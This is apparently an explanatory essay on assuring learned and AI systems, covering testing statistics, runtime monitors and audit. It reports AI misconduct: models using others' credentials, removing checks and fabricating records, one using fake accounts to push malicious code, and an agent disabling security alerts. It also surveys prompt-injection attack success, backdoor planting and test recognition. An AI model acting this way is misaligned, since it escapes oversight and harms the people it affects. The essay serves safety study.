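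Under the first possibility, the chance of 50,000 clean trials in a row is only 0.7%. Under the second, it is 99.9%, because the test only has to start during a streak of successes. The long clean record therefore favours the dangerous system. To avoid this problem, the assessor needs evidence before testing starts, such as reasons to think that the trials are independent or that the system may have no faults.

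### What prior confidence adds

Safety engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the prior belief she can justify and assumes the worst about everything else.

Suppose she has examined a system's design and is 95% confident that it has no faults. If it does have faults, its failure rate could be anything. A high rate would almost certainly have shown up in the tests. A tiny one could escape them but would rarely matter afterwards. The worst rate is in between. Let u be the chance that a faulty system gets through n hours of testing. After a clean test, the chance of a failure in the next m hours is

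0.05 × (u − u^(1 + m/n)) / (0.95 + 0.05u).

If m = n, this peaks at 1.3% when u is about one half. The table gives the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours, with and without the prior confidence.

| Clean hours of testing | No other information | 95% confidence in no faults (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no useful prediction | 5% |
| 100 | 91% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 0.2% |

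Bloomfield and Rushby describe the gain as roughly tenfold, because n clean hours now make another 10n likely. In the table, 100 clean hours leave at most a 3.6% chance of failure in the next 1,000 hours. But the assessor had most of that confidence before the tests, when the chance was already at most 5%. If she had no good reason for her initial 95% confidence, we can't rely on any figure in that column.

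Even a tenfold gain leaves 10⁹ hours out of reach, so engineers also proceed in stages, which they call bootstrapping. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of an airliner with perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification. That is far too few to predict the type's reliability over its whole life, but a regulator initially needs confidence only in a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they are evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, the first year involves 10⁵ hours of operation, and 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin.

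They accept a criticism from Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, that early users bear more risk than later ones, but they consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it begins from justified prior confidence, but not when it relies only on tests and miles driven.

### Prior confidence in a learned component

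Confidence in ordinary software comes from people who understand its design. Nobody understands a learned component that well, so confidence in it has to come from another source.

A proof about the network is one possible source of confidence. If the proof covers the whole operating domain, the network can break the property only if one of the proof's assumptions is false. Tests of the complete system check those assumptions, including the ones about sensors and rounding. A safety filter works similarly, except that the confidence is in the filter rather than the network.

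This option isn't available for most learned components. A photograph classifier that is right 85% of the time certainly has faults, so the prior confidence that it has none is zero, and the advantage in the table disappears. Similarly, no sensible assessor would claim that a chatbot could never give harmful advice.

Retraining can change every weight in a network, and therefore its answer to any input, whereas programmers who change one module of an ordinary program can often show that the rest is unaffected. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials goes back to zero after retraining. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for keeping some evidence from before a change, provided the assessor has grounds to believe that the change was an improvement.

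*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a related case in which the same car moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. The assessor starts with 80% confidence. After 200 clean trials in the new area, her confidence is 84.4%, and 1,000 clean trials in the old area would raise it to about 89.9%. Further trials in the old area add very little, because they can't remove the doubt about whether the new area is harder. That doubt is larger with language models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

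### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Some researchers try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. In the oldest method, reliability growth modelling, they record how failures become less frequent as programmers find and fix faults, then extrapolate the trend. But the last faults can cause failures extremely rarely. Edward Adams of IBM found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in large IBM products each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Fixing one such fault hardly improves the failure rate, and a program may have a great many of them.

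Testing a language model can reveal more than a pass or a fail, because the model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Researchers can therefore measure how likely a question is to produce a harmful reply, even if it never does so in testing. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular pattern as the number of questions grows. Suppose it is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest of 100 questions, 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000, and 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000. The exponent halves each time, so the forecast for 100,000 questions is about 10⁻¹. Jones and colleagues made successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

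This goes much further than 3/n, but it works only if the pattern continues and the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. It would also miss a failure that depends on one exact phrase, because similar questions would show no sign of it.

Importance sampling is another way to estimate rare failures. Testers choose dangerous situations much more often than they occur in use, then weight the results by how often they do occur. Suppose the hospital floor is wet for one delivery in 1,000. In 3,000 ordinary test deliveries, the robot would meet about three wet floors. If the testers instead make all 3,000 deliveries on wet floors and see 30 collisions, the collision rate on wet floors is about 1%. Since only one delivery in 1,000 meets a wet floor, that means about one wet-floor collision per 100,000 ordinary deliveries. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested this approach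 on small language models, with inputs from a precisely defined distribution. It gave better estimates than both plain sampling and a method that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers.

The correction requires knowing how often each situation occurs. The hospital could keep a log of wet floors, but nobody knows how often messages invented by an attacker will occur.

### What a failed attack shows

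A low failure rate in ordinary use gives little assurance if somebody can choose the inputs. If a system fails on one input in a trillion, an attacker who knows that input can make it fail every time. Security testers therefore search for failures, even though the search can't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

How much testers learn from an unsuccessful search depends on how likely the search was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a serious weakness. A failed search lowers that probability to about 9% if the search would find such a weakness 90% of the time, but only to about 47% if it would find it 10% of the time. Testers rarely know how often their search would find a real weakness. They can estimate this by planting weaknesses and counting how many the search finds, as SoundnessBench does for verifiers, but real weaknesses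 may be harder to find than planted ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how far these searches can fall short by testing 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop indirect prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads). Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used either a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

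| Defence | Approach | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | above 95% |
| RPO | add an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | train the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | train the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | use a separate detector | 71% |
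| MELON | run the model twice and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own evaluation where they could, so the figures aren't a ranking of the defences. They matter because they contrast with the earlier results, in which the fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

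Attack success also depended on the attacker's access and skill. Knowing MELON's design raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every one. A developer who had run only the automated search would have found nothing wrong in almost a third of those cases.

These figures come from determined attackers and don't predict how often ordinary criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But they point out that this kind of evaluation can't prove a defence robust, because the best possible result is that a serious attempt to break it fails.

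Testers can report how much effort an attack took. In December 2025, the UK government announced that experts at its AI Security Institute (AISI) had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but that the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold. This is progress against attackers with little time. It helps less once somebody publishes a method, because later attackers can copy it without repeating the search.

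More recent comparisons find large differences between models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the security startup Gray Swan tested models with 15 indirect prompt injection attacks. The attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against the most vulnerable model, from Nvidia, and 2.3% of the time against the best, a version of Google's Gemini 4. That is a good reason to prefer the Gemini model, but it puts no limit on how often a sixteenth attack, designed specifically for Gemini, could succeed.

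AI agents now carry out some of these searches. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe its behavior, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones. OpenAI uses these searches partly because some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use.

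### Backdoors that no test can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some weaknesses cannot be found by testing on any realistic budget, however skilled the testers are. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor. With a secret key, it can change a few insignificant digits in any application to make the classifier approve the loan.

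The proof uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier behaves exactly like one without the backdoor unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who found even one input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature without the key. At a common level of security, a random guess succeeds about once in 10³⁸ attempts, and experts believe that no practical method does much better. The bank would therefore learn nothing about the backdoor from a billion clean tests or a clever search.

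This theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nobody has proved, although online banking depends on them. The theorem also applies only to testers who see just the network's inputs and outputs. Someone who examined its weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simple types of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. Under further assumptions from cryptography and computational complexity, no efficient method can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. Researchers have not proved the same for the training of large language models.

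The stronger result also limits verifiers. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could often prove that honestly trained networks of this type are robust to small input changes. It could never prove this for backdoored networks, because a small change to any input can alter their answer. The verifier could then be used to detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out. So for any training method that allows such backdoors, no fast, sound verifier can certify more than a negligible share of the honest networks. A developer who wants a robustness proof has to use a training method designed to make one possible.

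Many attackers can't choose the weights or the random numbers and can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that the training procedure then has to learn the secret trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger was easy to learn and both failed when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which ordinary testing is unlikely to provide. The result also doesn't cover how to discover that a model has a trigger, only how to reconstruct it.

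The bank could avoid some of the danger without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company used them, although training would then take much more computation. Or it could limit the damage with a filter that refuses any loan above a fixed amount.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises tests can behave differently in tests than in use, even if no saboteur has planted a backdoor in it. If it does, its results on even a careful sample of tasks don't show how it behaves in use.

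Models are recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly reports whether recognizing a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

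Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but identifies 8,000 of them as tests. At most, only the other 2,000 can count as a sample of its ordinary behaviour, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. Even 0.15% is optimistic if most of the 2,000 are simple tasks that gave the model little opportunity to do harm.

Nobody knows exactly how many tests models recognise, either. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Researchers often look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

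Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether six models respect warnings with similar cases from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the reverse of the usual worry that a model will behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57–84% of the test cases, but in only 5–24% of the real ones.

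The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the difference. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. But if the explanation is right, even a failure in a test can be misleading. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models, though not for estimating a failure rate.

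When models can recognise a test, an improvement in their results can also be impossible to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models realising they were being tested.

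Some evaluators have already concluded that a clean result can be very weak evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence. Ivanov quotes this finding in a forum post, from Anthropic's safety report on the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests measuring how well a model could evade detection if it tried, for instance by noticing tests or controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A clean result is reassuring only if the model lacks these abilities. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations that also check whether a model can distinguish them from real use.

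Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. OpenAI has a new model continue real, anonymised conversations while another language model imitates the tools' replies. Small inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal that the conversation is a test. More capable models are better at detecting them, so a new generation may easily recognise a simulation that seemed real to the previous one.

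## What monitoring during operation adds

Even the most realistic test only imitates real use. A runtime monitor is a component that observes the system during real use and reports when a property fails or when an assumption behind a proof stops being true.

Unlike a safety filter, which checks an action before the system takes it, a monitor reports on what is already happening, and its report prevents nothing unless somebody or something responds. Ng and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents. They class permission gates as preventive, anomaly detection as detective, and automatic rollback as corrective. The same rule can serve in either role. If an agent has to wait while a program checks that it may delete a file, the program is a filter. If the agent deletes the file while the program writes a warning to a log, the program is a monitor, and it protects people only if

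time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby list what its sensors reported. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The laser sensor classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds, then alternated between the two before changing to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because of these changes, the software never determined where she was heading.

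A monitor that raises an alarm when an object's label changes for the second time would have done so 4.2 seconds before the impact. At 20 metres per second, the car in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking 2 seconds before reaching her. That leaves 2.2 seconds to respond. A computer can easily brake in that time, but a person who first has to look up and work out what the alarm means might not. The labels of harmless objects probably change repeatedly too, so this monitor could raise many false alarms.

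### "Violated", "satisfied" and "unknown"

A monitor has only the part of a run that has already happened. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the standard rule for what it can conclude:

- "violated" if every possible continuation breaks the property;
- "satisfied" if every possible continuation meets it;
- "unknown" otherwise.

Nothing that happens later can change the first two verdicts. The property determines which verdicts a monitor can reach.

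| Property | Can it return "violated"? | Can it return "satisfied"? |
|---|---|---|
| The lift doors never open between floors | yes | no |
| The lift is on the ground floor at midnight tonight | yes | yes |
| The lift eventually answers its first call | no | yes |
| The lift eventually answers every call | no | no |
| The lift answers every call within two minutes | yes | no |

A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. All safety properties are monitorable, because a violation that is still possible would show up at a definite moment, and once no violation is possible, the monitor can return "satisfied". But a monitor checking that a lift's doors never open between floors returns "unknown" for as long as the lift works properly, which means only that the doors have not opened between floors yet.

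The property "the lift eventually answers every call" is not monitorable. A monitor can never confirm it, because the lift could ignore a future call, and can never detect a violation, because the lift could still come for a waiting passenger. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives the same example with requests and acknowledgments. Adding a two-minute deadline to the lift property makes it a safety property, and therefore monitorable.

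*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) points out that monitorability doesn't guarantee a verdict. "The lift eventually answers its first call" is monitorable because a monitor can confirm it if the lift comes, but if the lift never comes, the monitor returns "unknown" forever. The paper proposes a stricter definition, under which a monitor has to detect either all the good runs or all the bad ones. People who rely on a monitor for protection need it to detect every bad run, which is possible only for safety properties.

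A monitor for a non-monitorable property can still be useful. For the rule "the backup runs on the first night, or else it runs again and again forever", the monitor returns "satisfied" if the backup runs on the first night, and otherwise its verdict stays "unknown" forever. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) note that engineers usually discard such properties. Their paper, *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, works out how to check them partially.

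Designers can also calculate in advance when a monitor could first return a verdict. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) does this for properties with deadlines. For example, a monitor that checks where a lift is at midnight can only return "unknown" before then. If the earliest possible verdict comes after the harm, the monitor can't prevent that harm.

All this assumes that the monitor can observe everything relevant. Suppose a pump's seal can crack, and the monitor measures only the pressure. If the pressure always falls within a second of a crack, the monitor detects every crack within a second. If the pressure never changes, it detects none. Bollig also describes a case in between, which for the pump would mean that the pressure always falls eventually, but with no limit on how long it takes. The monitor then detects every crack, but possibly not before the pump fails.

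### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

The simplest monitors check the safety property itself. For example, a conventional navigation system with no learned components can check whether a drone has left its permitted airspace. But this monitor detects a violation only after it has happened. A monitor that checks a proof's assumptions can give earlier warning, because an assumption often fails well before any harm occurs.

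Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a car that has to keep its distance from the car in front. It measures the distance in three ways:

- a laser sensor, whose manufacturer guarantees its accuracy only in air free of rain and snow;
- a radar, whose manufacturer guarantees its accuracy only if the car in front has at least a certain width;
- a camera with a neural network, which has no guarantee.

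The car uses the middle value of three distance measurements, from a laser, a radar and a camera. If the laser and the radar are both accurate to within half a metre, the middle value is too, however wrong the camera is, because it can't lie outside the range of those two. So the distance is provably accurate in dry air behind a wide enough car. Vin and colleagues use tests for all other conditions. A rain detector could therefore signal when the proof no longer applies, so that the software can slow the car down. The width of the car in front is harder to monitor, because the software has to measure it with the same kinds of sensors it uses for distance.

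Zheng and colleagues want engineers to write down each learned component's assumptions, including the sensor quality, the longest acceptable delay and the operating domain. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of a guess.

A monitor can also compare how a machine moves with how the model predicts it will move. For the hospital robot, it can check whether the brakes slow the robot as quickly as its proof assumes, which they don't on a wet floor. Only hard braking tests this assumption, because the robot can still stop gently on a wet floor. If the robot first brakes hard when a person is in the way, the monitor will detect the problem, but the brakes will already be fully on and the robot won't be able to do anything else.

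The robot could instead brake hard for a fraction of a second every 5 metres and measure how much it slows. If it slows too little, it reduces its speed to one at which its filter also works on a wet floor. It may still travel about 5 metres on a wet floor before it detects this. The proof no longer depends on the floor being dry, but it does depend on nobody getting in the way during those 5 metres.

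These checks compare a measurement with a limit. Engineers can prove that the comparison is correct, and they often know the sensor's maximum error, so they can set the limit to allow for it. The monitor then never misses a violation as long as the sensor's error stays within that maximum.

### Monitoring the learned component

Nobody can write an equally simple check for whether a photograph is too different from the ones a network was trained on. Developers therefore use unfamiliar-input detectors, also called out-of-distribution detectors. Most examine the network itself. Some measure how far its internal numbers for the photograph are from those for the training examples, and others measure how uncertain it is about the label.

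Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement shows whether an input is unfamiliar. A network that has seen thousands of cats can still be uncertain about a blurred photograph of one. And a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes from either.

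In one experiment, a standard detector had to pick out photographs of dogs as unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The usual score for this is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The detector scored 0.537. The network had learned which features distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and dogs have most of those features too.

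Larger networks and more data did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the network's internal numbers, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even this classifier couldn't separate the two cleanly on the harder image sets. Using only the most useful of these numbers improved one standard detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the numbers that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others.

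In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible under several sets of conditions, though they note that some of these conditions may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that learning can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between them.

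They also prove that detection becomes possible if there is a known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar readings. Suppose a detector has seen the familiar readings 10, 12 and 15, and every unfamiliar reading is more than 1 away from every familiar one. Then any reading within 1 of 10, 12 or 15 must be familiar. The detector flags everything else, including familiar readings it hasn't seen yet, so it misses no unfamiliar reading, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because the data have convenient properties such as this. But nobody can guarantee such a gap for unanticipated situations.

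Developers of language models use learned monitors to look for misbehaviour. Some monitors read a model's answers and written reasoning, while others read its activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic increasingly needs monitors that read activations. Its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Anthropic already bases monitors in production on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

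### Ten real alarms among ten thousand

A learned monitor sometimes misses misbehaviour and sometimes raises a false alarm. Suppose an AI system takes 10 million actions a day, of which one in a million is harmful. A monitor detects 99% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. It then produces

- 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms, and
- 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

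Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of actions correctly. Raising its detection rate to 100% would hardly change this ratio, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

If a person needs five minutes to review an alarm, 10,000 alarms take about 830 hours, so the company needs more than 100 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer handles about 96 alarms a day and sees a real one roughly once every two working weeks. They are unlikely to all stay alert. If they wrongly dismiss a third of the real alarms, the combined detection rate falls to 66%.

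For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the developers would need to run the monitor on about 3 million actions known to be harmless without a single false alarm. They could also pass the alarms to a second monitor with the same error rates. If its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, only about 10 false alarms would remain, but the same harmless actions may well set off both monitors.

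Reviewing whole tasks instead of single actions can also help. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's staff found three intrusions into other organisations' systems after reviewing 141,000 test runs. If each intrusion happened in one run, a monitor that raised false alarms on 0.1% of runs would have produced about 141 false alarms along with the three real ones. A small team could review those in two days. But a run contains many actions, so keeping the false-alarm rate per run that low is harder.

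The company could let software respond to every alarm without human review. If the software only pauses an action for a few seconds, 10,000 unnecessary pauses among 10 million actions would cause very little disruption. But a false alarm that triggers an emergency stop on a motorway could itself cause a crash.

Developers know the detection rate least well because harmful actions are rare and those that a monitor misses usually leave no record of the mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that it may have to observe a system for a long time to find rare failures. It adds that blocking an action also limits what developers can learn about what the model would otherwise have done.

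### From a silent assumption to a checked one

The intrusions that Anthropic found show what can happen when nobody checks an assumption. They took place during cybersecurity tests, in which the models ran without their usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured its test environment. Anthropic paused such tests. Before resuming them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it made changes that include a system that detects when a model gets internet access, blocks the access immediately and alerts the people in charge.

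Checking whether a test computer has connected to the internet is much easier than checking whether a model's actions are harmful. But the check helps only where safety depends on isolation. When Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of AISI's tests, the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so they would have learned nothing new from an alarm for internet access.

A monitor changes what a proof has to assume. Without one, the proof that the hospital robot never hits a stationary person assumes that the floor is dry. With the brake test, the proof instead assumes that the test works, that the robot slows down whenever it fails the test, and that nobody gets in its way between the floor becoming wet and the next test. There are more assumptions now, but they should fail much less often than the dry-floor assumption, because wet floors are common.

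The monitor and its alarm become part of the trusted base, so Anderson's rule that a reference monitor must be tamperproof applies to them too. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought its user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered them.

Monitoring also makes operating experience more informative. Suppose the robot makes 3,000 deliveries without a collision. That record alone shows with 95% confidence that it has a collision on at most one delivery in 1,000. If the brake test failed on 60 of those deliveries, the hospital also learns that the original assumption is false 2% of the time and that the robot avoided collisions partly by luck.

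If the test passed every time, the hospital can also conclude with 95% confidence that the floor is too wet on at most one delivery in 1,000. The proof applies to the other deliveries. If somebody gets in the way on one delivery in 100, regardless of how wet the floor is, the collision rate is at most about one in 100,000. But wet floors and people in the way may well be related, because whoever has just mopped the floor is likely to still be there.

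### When to withdraw a claim

A monitor can automatically detect a defeater, which is a specific reason to withdraw a claim in an assurance case. Self-driving car engineers use safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold casts doubt on a claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for these indicators.

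Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a self-driving car keeps at least one metre away from pedestrians. Breaking this rule harms nobody, but it suggests that the more important claim, that the car doesn't hit pedestrians, may be at risk. They say that one car with too many violations may have a dirty or faulty sensor, while too many across a whole fleet suggest that the design or the assurance case is wrong.

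Engineers have to allow for chance when they choose the thresholds. Suppose the assurance case claims that a car breaks the one-metre rule at most once per 1,000 kilometres on average. If that is true and the violations are independent, a car has at most about a 0.4% chance of five or more violations in 1,000 kilometres. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, about four could reach that number by chance, so five violations are a reason to inspect the car but not to stop the fleet. If the fleet has 1,500 violations when the claim allows for at most 1,000 expected violations, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the company should withdraw the claim.

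Some indicators appear only after harm has occurred. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes. Less serious failures can lead to repairs before anyone is hurt, which is why airlines have to report all incidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. AI developers can use similar indicators before a system is in use. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour during training, and uses that rate to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run.

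### Harm that nobody can undo

A monitor that detects only the harm itself cannot protect against irreversible harm. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a strategy of failing and recovering does not directly apply to systems whose risks are existential or irreversible, but they suggest using the same technology to detect near misses and give early warning.

Designers can sometimes give reviewers more time to respond to an alarm by making an action reversible. If an agent deletes a database, even an alarm one second later is too late to save the data unless a copy exists, but keeping a copy for a day gives a reviewer a day to respond. Ng and colleagues suggest that, before accepting an agent's work as finished, a system could require evidence that a database change can be reversed within ten minutes.

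This doesn't work for every action. Once an agent has sent a patient's records to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure. The system has to wait for the check before it sends anything, which turns the monitor into a filter. At the false-alarm rate above, it would hold back 10,000 harmless actions a day until somebody reviewed them.

Early warning also requires engineers to know what to watch for. They know to monitor a car's distance from pedestrians because they have long experience of how cars hit people. For a kind of harm that has never occurred, they have to guess the warning signs, and they have no past cases from which to estimate how often a monitor would miss them.

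## What independent audit adds

The company that builds an AI system usually also writes its specification, runs its tests and chooses what its monitors look for. In an independent audit, people from outside the development team examine that work. A proof might seem to need no such examination, because a sound proof checker gives the same answer whoever runs it. But no proof checker can establish:

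- whether the formal statement means what people wanted it to mean;
- whether the assumptions are true;
- whether the system in use is the one that the proof or test was about;
- whether the developer has left out unfavourable results.

An auditor at the hospital could ask why the robot's specification covers only people who stand still, test the brakes herself on a wet floor, and compare the software on the robots with the version in the proof. The robot's engineers could do this too, but if they forgot about wet floors when they wrote the proof, they may well forget them again when they check it. And if the launch date depends on the result, they have a reason not to check carefully.

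Leaving out results can make accurate statistics worthless. Suppose the robot has a collision on 1% of deliveries. Its chance of completing 300 deliveries without one is about 5%. If the company runs 20 trials of 300 deliveries each, the chance that at least one trial is collision-free is about 63%. The company could then publish only a collision-free trial, and every number in the publication would be true. An auditor with the records of all 20 trials would find about 60 collisions.

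### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical: the reviewers did not build the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial: the reviewers answer to different managers, choose what to examine, and can report problems without the developers' approval.
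- Financial: somebody outside the development organisation controls the budget, so the developers can't end a review by cutting its funds.

An engineer from the next team may have technical independence and neither of the others.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets how independent a system's assessors must be, depending on the system's safety integrity level (SIL). For a system that works continuously, SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 up to one per 100 million hours.

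| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | a separate person |
| SIL 2 | a separate person, or a separate department if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 3 | a separate department, or a separate organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 4 | a separate organisation |

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, instead lists objectives that developers must meet and marks those that need independence.

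| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | major | 62 | 5 |
| D | minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | none | 0 | 0 |

In DO-178C, level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more that require independence. For verification, independence means only that someone other than the author checks the work, and that person can be a colleague at the same company. Aviation relies on a government regulator for managerial and financial independence.

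### The Boeing 737 MAX

One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that the sensor fault would set off, so Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS and those alarms together.

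The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing belonged to this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Boeing managed and paid the people who checked its aircraft on the government's behalf.

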